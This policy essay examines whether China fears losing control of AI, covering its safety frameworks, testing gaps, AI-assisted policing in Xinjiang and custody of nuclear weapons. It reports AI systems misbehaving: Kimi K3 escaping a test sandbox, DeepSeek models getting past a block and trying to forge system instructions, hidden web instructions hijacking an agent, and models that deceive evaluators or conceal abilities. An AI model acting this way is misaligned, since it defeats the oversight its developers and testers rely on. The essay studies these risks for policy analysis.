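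A third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). It covers models that obtain permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators and conceal their abilities, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). By then developers had seen some of this behaviour in their own models. In two years the drafters had moved from speculating about self-awareness to listing faults that engineers could look for.

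The framework still does not require companies to look for them. Its second version sorts risks into five levels, partly by how intelligent the system is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A regulator could attach duties to these levels, such as an outside test for anything in the top two. But the research firm SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties linked to capability in the latest version, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

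TC260's advice can become a requirement in practice. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the framework may preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The political tests also began as a technical document, and companies follow them because they need officials to accept their filings. But according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has relied on annual updates to the framework since the generative AI rules, instead of rushing out more binding law.

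The national emergency plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, revised in early 2025, also covers AI. It directs officials to prepare for AI security incidents, as they do for earthquakes and epidemics, but gives developers no guidance on preventing them. More detailed guidance on AI emergencies, issued in September 2025, barely covers the risks of frontier models, according to AI Safety in China.

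The guidelines on AI agents that the internet regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closest to what a government afraid of losing control would want. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These provisions cover correction and approval, two of the five meanings of control. But developers are only expected to improve their abilities, which is a weaker demand than proving that they have them. For example, a developer would have improved if its agents ignored nine in ten stop commands last year and ignore eight in ten this year.

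| Document | Date | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public | Content tests, security assessment and filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 | No | Loss of control as a future possibility |
| National emergency plan | Early 2025 | No, it directs officials | Preparation for AI incidents |
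| Framework, second version | September 2025 | No | A principle of preventing loss of control |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidance, with no known test to pass | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
| Framework, third version | September 2026 | No | Deceiving evaluators and concealing abilities |

Officials have also warned about a particular agent, OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and that became popular in China in early 2026. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data, and that it might misinterpret what its users wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's mascot, which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. Posts about the manual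 passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China. The emergency team was worried partly about an agent doing the wrong thing, while the ministry's warning about misinformation was closer to the party's usual concerns.

### What developers test and publish

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published, model-specific safety result for only 31 of them (3.6%). For 22 of those, the result came out after launch.

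The method makes the figure look somewhat worse than it is. As Arab 48 explains, a result for a company's main model did not count for other sizes and versions, so a company that tested one model carefully and released it in ten sizes would score 10%. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But a result on toxic language or privacy alone was enough to count, and no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

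Publication is also an imperfect measure of effort, because companies prepare their political tests for the regulator, not the public. The more telling difference is that officials require the political tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, runs AI safety evaluations, but it invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

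Strict rules on political content have not made Chinese models safe in other respects. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how China Media Project researchers easily got DeepSeek-R1 and an Alibaba chatbot to give instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model helped them with offensive cyber operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

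These are failures to prevent misuse, not loss of control. Concordia AI, which tests leading Chinese and foreign models and calculates a risk index, provides the most useful independent figures on loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that over one year the highest index Concordia had recorded rose by 50% for loss of control and 31% for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models became riskier and then safer on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but the report does not describe the same recovery for loss of control. Concordia's next report, in May 2026, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to the headline in Concordia's *AI Safety in China*.

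This is roughly what one would expect if companies worked hardest on the problems that customers and officials complain about. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb can cause a scandal the day after its release, while a tendency to hide mistakes during long tasks may not embarrass anyone for years.

### Who studies loss of control

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of the most direct Chinese work on loss of control. Its researchers test models in seven areas, including strategic deception, AI research that escapes supervision, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area, they try to define a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. In the first results, published in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow line on self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through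 a problem in steps before answering, crossed it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the February update, adds methods for reducing the risks, including "out-of-control risks".

A government that feared losing control of AI would want tests like these. It would presumably also want to require a response when a model crossed a risk threshold, but no response is currently required. The laboratory's guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", which says that safety and capability should rise together, like the diagonal on a graph. That is less demanding than stopping until safety catches up, and the laboratory also builds models.

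ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* concludes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". The article estimates that Western philanthropists give the field $250 million to $600 million a year. Chinese billionaires could match that, but the 2016 charity law puts charities under the party's leadership, and donors mostly stick to approved causes such as education and health. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities supervise them. The party worries about independent organisations as well as AI, and its restrictions on them make it harder to pay people to study how to control AI.

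The Chinese state pays for safety research that donors might support elsewhere, so charitable funding is only part of the total. The state's share is hard to estimate. According to ChinaTalk, none of the large state-backed institutions works mainly on safety, so even their full budgets would not show how much they spend on it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which advises the government, has no staff or budget of its own. There is also no good count of the people who write and check the political tests, although every company with a public chatbot needs people to do this work.

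*The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2024 survey by Concordia AI, found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the preceding six months, with 11 groups writing a substantial share of them. Output has grown since, and the Shanghai laboratory now accounts for about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which gives the laboratory's testers a direct route to the people who write the standards.

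Concerns about losing control of AI still compete with other priorities. According to AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because, in its view, it was unlikely to happen soon. The ranking predates the accidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### When a Chinese model misbehaves

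In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, had escaped a test environment developed by the UK AI Security Institute, though Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes that environment as misconfigured. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, and Chinese regulators do not appear to have commented in public. Kimi K3 was already openly available to developers, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), so there were copies that neither Moonshot nor Beijing could recall or switch off.

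Chinese laboratories disclose some misbehaviour in technical papers. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds DeepSeek the most forthcoming. The company reported that a model had reached an outside website despite a block, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers he reviewed describes a model breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming another organisation.

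If that happened, the public might not find out. National measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

These arrangements suit a regime that wants control for itself, since it learns about accidents without having to tell anyone else. But they depend on officials passing the reports up, which those in Wuhan failed to do at the start of COVID-19. Kendra Schaefer draws a related lesson from the pandemic in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks a major AI security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases, and that Beijing would be more likely to close itself off than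 to share what had happened.

### Has fear of losing control delayed anything?

No Chinese rule is publicly known to have delayed a model's release or deployment for fear of loss of control. The nearest example is Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk. Z.ai kept the most sensitive features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

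The company made this choice itself, out of concern that people would use the model for attacks. It planned to publish the weights eventually and acknowledged that it could not then control how people modified them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A ruler who mainly feared AI he could not correct would find that plan hard to accept.

The government has been more willing to restrict models for commercial and strategic reasons. From June 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led private talks on limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models in China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The stated concern was technology reaching Western competitors, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls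 on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). In July, Rebecca Arcesati warned in DigiChina that it was unclear whether concerns about leaks or alignment had prompted the discussion. By late October, China had new export controls, which Concordia AI did not expect to end open-weight releases. Keeping a model in China makes it easier to stop only if its developer also keeps the weights private.

Chinese regulators are willing to ban uses of AI. They have barred AI partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They could also write a rule against selling agents that ignore instructions if they wanted to.

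Chinese officials might not need a rule, however, because they could delay a release with a phone call. Neither the company nor the official would have much reason to mention it, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence in China than in a country where the government had to publish an order and defend it in court. But an unpublished order is a poor way to change an industry, because other companies can't prepare for a requirement they have never heard of.

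*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) offers another explanation for the light rules, one that doesn't depend on how dangerous officials think AI is. It argues that Chinese policy moves in cycles between control and growth, depending on how leaders see the economy and China's technical position. Leaders are willing to impose strict rules when they feel confident, and they relax them when they feel behind. Both this theory and fear of AI would predict tighter rules as Chinese models catch up with American ones. But if the economy weakened while the models became more dangerous, a government afraid of its AI would keep the rules instead of loosening them as the cycle predicts.

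Some experts want a rule that would apply in either case. According to Colville, Zeng Yi, a scientist who signed the IDAIS statements, wrote on 30 September 2026 in *Study Times*, a party newspaper for officials, that nobody should deploy artificial superintelligence until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. The party would give up little for now by adopting that rule, because nobody has such a system yet.

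Requiring developers to prove that they can interrupt today's agents during a long task would burden them more, since some products would fail. TC260 has begun the technical work. Its report on agents discusses limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene, and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, according to AI Safety in China. Most of the report concerns ordinary problems such as data leaks. If the regulator made an interruption test a condition of release, as it did with the 2,000 questions, a Chinese company might for the first time have to delay a product because the company could not stop it.

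## Why does China keep people in its AI-assisted policing?

Chinese police software picks out suspects, but people investigate many of its alerts and make the arrests. This is what we would expect under the strong version of the self-interest argument, in which a regime afraid of losing control leaves arrests and force to human enforcers. But the regime might keep people for other reasons. The software may not be good enough to replace them, officials may want the jobs, or the Communist Party may prefer to police neighbourhoods through the people who live in them.

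### From an alert to a detention

The best-documented case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used during the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the phone app officials used to access the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. They could read the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but they had no password and learned little about how the central system worked.

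Suppose a household suddenly uses much more electricity than usual. The platform sends a local official an alert with the dates and the meter reading. The official investigates and chooses an explanation from a menu that includes a new appliance, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The official then records whether the police should investigate in depth, and why.

Other alerts concerned people who used a phone registered to someone else, whose car had dropped out of the tracking system, or who had stayed abroad "too long", a term no Chinese law defines. Officials also had to record whether people used any of 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. In all these cases, a person decided whether to take the matter further.

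Much of the platform seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating anyone who buys petrol for a car registered to someone else. A rule like that can be wrong or cruel, but it can't develop aims of its own, so keeping officials involved in 2017 is weak evidence of whether the regime feared AI.

Officials had less to decide when a checkpoint recognised someone by face, identity card or phone. The code suggests that the resulting alert came with one of three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had been out of detention for a week when he set off an alarm entering a shopping mall. He told the police that he had been released because he was innocent. The police, who did not claim to have decided to flag him, advised him to stay away from public places and said that "they" updated the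 list every day.

The app also helped supervisors watch the officials. It logged officers' locations when they submitted information, and it scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Failure could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the same campaign detained officials it considered disloyal. Officials therefore took a greater personal risk by clearing a neighbour than by passing the case to the police.

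### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents, show what happened to the people the platform flagged. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, had linguists and other experts examine the documents, and a specialist in classified Chinese documents called them "very authentic". The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019).

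One of the documents, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people there that week.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
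| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. The numbers flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total, and the local figures for surveillance exceed their total by 52. These errors are too small to change the overall picture, and the figures for Kashgar, which had about two-thirds of the cases, add up exactly.

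Officials detained or interned 67% of the people flagged, although the Irish Times' *China Cables* says they judged almost everyone flagged to be worthy of detention or internment. Adding the 5,508 people they were "temporarily unable" to detain raises the share to about 90%, but officials may not have wanted to detain all of those. The bulletin lists the problems officials ran into, including people who had moved away, people using a dead person's documents, and phones registered under the wrong name.

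The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Even if all 419 missing cases were people who had been cleared, officials still detained, sent to camps or surveilled about 98% of those they were able to deal with. They seem to have checked whether they had the right person much more often than whether that person was dangerous.

Local authorities had some discretion over public officials and students. An official with no proven problem could write a guarantee through their employer, and a student could receive "criticism and education". For everyone else, the bulletin told local authorities to choose a measure based on the tags the platform had attached, with more tags leading to harsher treatment.

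The bulletin described local checking as mediocre, but not as too harsh. In a handwritten note, the senior security official Zhu Hailun told party secretaries and police chiefs to check more intensively and report the results. He had sent a similar note nine days earlier with the Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), which counted 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Party officials were in charge of the software, and they used that position to demand more from their subordinates.

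*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, but that police were under orders to follow it without question. This is hard to reconcile with the forms that asked officers for their own opinion. The order may have covered only some alerts, or officers may have understood which opinion they were expected to have.

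Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2017. Sania and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison includes the platform, acknowledge gaps in public information about covert systems. Public information doesn't show who makes the final decision on an alert today, or how far machine learning has replaced the simple rules.

### The people around the machines

The platform needed many people. Since 2014, Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials from government agencies, state-owned companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly, according to Human Rights Watch. A campaign that began in October 2016 also required officials to stay in Muslim families' homes. The region has a dense network of street-corner police stations. It also uses the grid system, first tried in Beijing in 2004, which divides a population into small units for public services and closer surveillance. The June bulletin also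 mentions "ten household joint defence", in which neighbours watch for trouble together.

Elsewhere in China, grid workers keep track of residents in their assigned areas, auxiliary police support regular officers, and informants report what they hear. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the regime's surveillance depends more on organising people than on advanced technology, and he estimates that informants make up roughly 1% of the population.

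The people involved in China's AI-assisted policing notice things that sensors miss. In Xinjiang, the authorities considered it suspicious if someone did not socialise with neighbours or often avoided using the front door. A camera might record someone avoiding the front door, but it takes a person living nearby to notice that someone keeps away from the neighbours. Much of the software's information about a household came from an official who had visited the home.

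Censorship also combines people with software. AI now deletes much banned material within seconds, but Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still recruit human reviewers. These reviewers handle satire, coded language, sudden changes in what is politically sensitive, and posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. On a platform sold by the technology company Baidu, software sorts the posts and people judge the difficult ones. Baidu says it uses their decisions to train the software further, which reduces the work left for reviewers.

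The state is also paying for language models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because companies see little profit in building them. It probably wouldn't do this if it valued the human reviewers as a safeguard against AI.

### Facial recognition and police hiring

The clearest evidence that software replaces some police comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether local governments bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest. The paper uses news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It also uses nearly three million government contracts to identify purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

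They compared unrest in each prefecture with its purchases in the next quarter:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + other controls

The prefecture effect accounts for lasting differences between prefectures, such as a rich city that always buys more, and the quarter effect accounts for changes across the whole country. β therefore measures how much more than usual a prefecture bought after more unrest than usual.

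An increase in unrest of one standard deviation raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations, the estimated value of β. In the study's data, that means roughly 18 extra incidents were followed by 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it is unlikely to affect the police technology budget directly. Using only this unrest, they found a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38.

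The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect in places where police had bought one standard deviation more AI. AI purchases by banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference.

Police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying the technology, and desk officers made up a larger share of the recruits. Cameras may have replaced some patrols while departments needed more people to interpret what the cameras recorded. But a department that distrusted its software might also hire desk officers to check it, so the larger share of desk officers doesn't show why departments keep people. The fall in hiring is more informative, although a department can hire fewer recruits without cutting existing staff.

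The study also shows that local governments facing more unrest bought more AI, as one would expect if rulers fear crowds and disloyal enforcers more than software. But facial recognition is fairly safe for a ruler to buy because, although it can misidentify faces, it doesn't make plans of its own.

### Language models and drones

Language models can weigh evidence and recommend what to do, which brings police closer to the kind of system a ruler might have reason to fear. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain, a platform that combines data from across the city, was using DeepSeek-R1, released the month before. Ryan and colleagues found that many police bureaus made similar announcements that year, often mentioning risk prediction, dispatch and data analysis. The police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their system could analyse suspects' movements to help deploy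 officers.

Some of these announcements may have been attempts to look modern, and Ryan and colleagues think such uses are still at an early stage. But a county police force that adopts a model within weeks of its release has probably not spent much time checking whether the model would hide its mistakes.

Police are also buying drones. A patrol unit in Jiujiang, a city in south-eastern China, reported in 2024 that it had more than 560 of them covering 4,200 square kilometres. Police use the drones for surveillance, but officers still make the arrests. In Hangzhou in 2020, for example, software recognised a fugitive on the street and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

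AI systems may be able to handle minor offences without an officer. A procurement document for part of Shanghai's Pudong district describes a system that will "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against illegal parking and unlicensed street vendors. It isn't clear what this involves, but the system could identify a car's owner and issue a fine electronically. An arrest is harder to automate because somebody has to take hold of the suspect. Restricting where Alim could go was easier, because a change to a list was enough to set off an alarm when he entered the mall.

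### Judges who may not be replaced

China's highest court has gone further than the police in reserving decisions for people. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, but stressed that AI would only assist and would never make rulings. As worded, this rule would stop judges from handing over cases even if the software improved, so it does not rest only on the limits of current software. But the same document called for "continuously expanding" the uses of AI in the courts, so judges may end up with less and less to do before signing a ruling.

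In Shanghai, a platform called the 206 System helps prosecutors and judges assess whether suspects meet the conditions for arrest and how dangerous they are. Two academics with inside access found that decisions such as those on bail and detention drew on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose its data, methods or accuracy. In Shenzhen, a court uses another system to draft judgments from information the judge has confirmed. The court initially limited it to civil and commercial cases but aimed to extend it to all kinds.

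Shanghai prosecutors also use a language model to check their decisions. If it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor must give reasons and complete an approval form for a senior official. The same applies if the model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation. In both examples, which Ryan and colleagues quote from a Chinese account, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model.

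Suppose a prosecutor handles 100 cases and disagrees with the model in ten. Contesting a case takes an hour of paperwork and tries her superior's patience, so she contests only the three that trouble her most. The records will list 97 agreements, though she agreed in only 90 cases. If engineers then use those records to improve the model, they will reinforce seven answers she thought were wrong.

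### Four explanations

All four explanations can account for people being there now, but they predict different things about what will happen as AI improves.

| Reason for keeping people | Prediction as AI improves | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of AI | People stay and gain real power to overrule it | The rule that AI may never make court rulings |
| Technical limits | People leave each task once software can do it well | Lower police hiring, and reviewers kept for satire and minority languages |
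| Jobs and patronage | People stay even where they have little to do | Little direct evidence |
| Mobilising citizens | Neighbourhood work continues even when sensors could collect the same facts | Home visits and household groups alongside mass surveillance |

The self-interest argument depends on China keeping people involved because its leaders distrust AI. The court rule fits that explanation, but a regime might want human judges for other reasons, such as making verdicts look legitimate or having someone to blame for a bad one. Practice in police stations and prosecutors' offices fits it poorly, because leaders who feared AI would make it easy to overrule a model, and Shanghai has made it harder. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* describes Chinese leaders as having embraced AI after earlier hesitation, and as urging officials to use it in everything from farming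 to the courts.

Technical limits best explain why China keeps people in its AI-assisted policing. People still do the work that software does badly, such as recognizing satire, and the work that requires a body, such as making an arrest. Software replaces them once it works well enough, and the state pays to improve it where it still fails. Ryan and colleagues expect further advances to remove most of the remaining need for human censors. If this explanation is right, the human role in Chinese policing is temporary, and better robots would do more to end it than any change of policy.

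Patronage is probably not the main reason for keeping people, because police hiring fell after departments bought AI. Still, local officials surely like having jobs to give out, and a police chief may measure his importance by the size of his force. The 200,000 home visitors in Xinjiang are not good evidence of job creation, because they came from existing employers and found the work exhausting. One official wrote that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from meeting the platform's demands. Patronage might be clearer in the numbers of auxiliary police and grid workers than in regular police recruitment.

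The party's tradition of mobilising citizens gives it a reason to keep people in policing even if cameras could see everything. An official who sleeps in a family's home collects information, but he also reminds the family that the party can enter whenever it likes. Such visits also involve the visitors in the repression and let superiors see who is reluctant. If mobilisation matters this much, neighbourhood work should continue long after software handles the records, although visitors may spend less time asking questions and more time showing the party's presence.

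Technical limits and mobilisation together fit the evidence better than distrust does. Software is taking over more of the sorting and watching, while people make the arrests and maintain the party's presence in the neighbourhood. Keeping people in these roles could still protect the regime against an AI system it could no longer control, because the system would need them to carry out its instructions. But that protection would be accidental, and officials who have learned not to question the software might carry out bad instructions just as readily.

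### Would anyone say no?

A low rate of disagreement with the software does not by itself prove that people defer to it, because it was introduced into systems that already discouraged them from saying no. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, but judges were reluctant to acquit long before they had language models. Officials in Xinjiang were under pressure from the party to detain people, and might have sent nearly as many to the camps from a handwritten list.

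Human approval therefore did little to protect the people flagged in the Xinjiang cases, but it was more useful to the authorities. Officials found errors in the records and located people the platform had lost track of. They also left their names on each decision, so superiors knew which official to punish.

Checks by officials would be a poor defence against software that failed in a less obvious way. Suppose the Xinjiang platform had started to flag people at random. Officials would have noticed if many of them were dead or had moved away. But if they were all at home, the officials might well have sent most of them to the camps, and the next bulletin would have looked much the same.

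A government could test whether its checkers are paying attention by inserting false alerts into the system and counting how many they reject. It could also ask prosecutors to explain a random sample of the cases in which they agreed with the model, whereas Shanghai asks them to explain when they disagree. Either test would take little effort.

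## Do authoritarian militaries keep people in command of weapons?

Authoritarian rulers faced a control problem with nuclear weapons long before they faced one with AI. A ruler needs officers who will launch a missile when he orders it and at no other time. The Soviet Union and China both dealt with this partly by storing warheads away from the units that would fire them. But moving a warhead to a missile takes time, and a country that fears a surprise attack may decide it cannot wait.

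### Who holds the warheads

In the early 1960s, the KGB guarded Soviet nuclear depots and escorted warheads in special railway cars to the units that would use them, according to an informant's account in a CIA report (1963). The informant was unsure what one of the generals he named did, so he may not have known the whole system. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate looked after the weapons themselves, including the warheads sent to Cuba in 1962, as the National Security Archive describes. The Federation of American Scientists considers it virtually impossible for an unauthorised person to get through the layers of protection around the depots.

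A Soviet officer who wanted to use a stored warhead without permission would therefore have needed help from people outside his chain of command. In terms of McMahon and Slantchev's model, separate custody weakens a general against his ruler but also slows his response to an enemy.

China has gone further. Rules from 1967 put its nuclear missile units directly under the Central Military Commission, the party's top military body, according to the encyclopedia article *People's Liberation Army Rocket Force*. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers. It keeps most in regional depots and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. Analysts believe that in a crisis the force would pass through six stages of alert. Base commanders would receive authority to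 launch only at the fourth stage, and would still have to wait for a formal order from the Commission.

Xi Jinping's purges of the military may have made him more reluctant to release the warheads from their depots. In July 2023 the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, both lost their posts to officers from the navy and the air force. US intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some missile silos with lids that did not work properly. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times. Depots also protect against theft and accidents, so fear of disloyal officers is probably only part of the reason for using them.

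China's new weapons are harder to reconcile with storing warheads separately. China has been building about 350 new silos, 320 of them for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of these 320 silos, but Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, and nobody outside China knows whether the missiles carry warheads. Some US officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that Chinese submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but they could not confirm this. If it is true, the party already trusts some crews with nuclear weapons far from any depot.

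The Pentagon also believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before incoming ones land. In December 2024 China test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the report of the exercise does not say whether the battalion had a nuclear role. They think China may simply want to be able to disperse and launch quickly in a crisis.

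If China adopts launch on warning, it will have to keep warheads with its missile battalions, because a battalion with five minutes to launch cannot wait for a warhead from the Qinling mountains. China's leaders will give up some protection against their own officers in exchange for protection against an American attack. They will also depend more on the sensors and software they use to judge whether an attack is real.

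### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union faced the related risk that an American attack would kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. It responded with Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which came into service in 1985. Much of the public information about Perimeter comes from interviews. The best-known account, by Nicholas Thompson in Wired, relies on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

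In Thompson's account, a senior official first had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it was still connected to the General Staff. A working connection implied that someone could still give orders, and Perimeter would eventually shut down if there were no further signs of attack. If the connection had failed, authority to launch passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

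Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three such officers, and sensors that measured ground movement, light and air pressure. A launch order would have sent up command missiles to broadcast codes from about thirty miles above the earth to the surviving nuclear missiles. Those missiles could then have launched even if their crews were dead.

Perimeter therefore automated the detection of an attack, the check on whether the leaders had survived, and most of the work of passing on the order. The duty officers, whose bunkers Yarynich visited in the early 1980s (West Hawaii Today, 2012), still had to decide whether to launch. They would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow. But unlike the officials in Xinjiang who checked the police platform's alerts, they would have had no superior left to punish them for refusing to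 launch.

Soviet leaders reportedly considered a version of the system without the officers and rejected it. Their reasons are poorly documented, but the risk of a false alarm is the obvious one. The system might have registered an earthquake and a broken cable as a successful attack on Moscow, and nobody could have called the missiles back. Even the rejection is uncertain, because *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes conflicting interviews with former Soviet officials. Some doubted that the system was ever fully deployed, while others suggested that it may have been fully automatic.

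In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, both interviewed by Thompson, said that Perimeter was supposed to restrain Soviet leaders. Suppose a leader receives a warning that has a 10% chance of being real. If he could lose his only chance to retaliate by waiting, he may launch at once and start a war over what is probably a false alarm. He can wait for better information if he knows that retaliation will happen even after his death.

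This explanation may be flattering, since Yarynich had spent his career on such systems. But it partly explains the secrecy around Perimeter, which Yarynich later called utter stupidity. A system the Americans didn't know about couldn't deter them, but it could still calm a Soviet leader who knew about it. According to the blog Russian Defense Policy, a general named Yesin said in an interview that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

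The Soviet Perimeter system is weak evidence that autocrats will share command with machines, because it was supposed to act only when the leaders could not. A ruler loses no power to a machine that acts after his death. He would give up much more if he let it decide while he was alive, and the Soviet leadership does not seem to have considered that.

### "Intelligentised" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, is planning for AI throughout its forces. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation (machines such as tanks and ships), informatisation (networks, sensors and precision weapons) and 智能化, or "intelligentisation" (AI). *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligentisation as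 one of Xi Jinping's top priorities.

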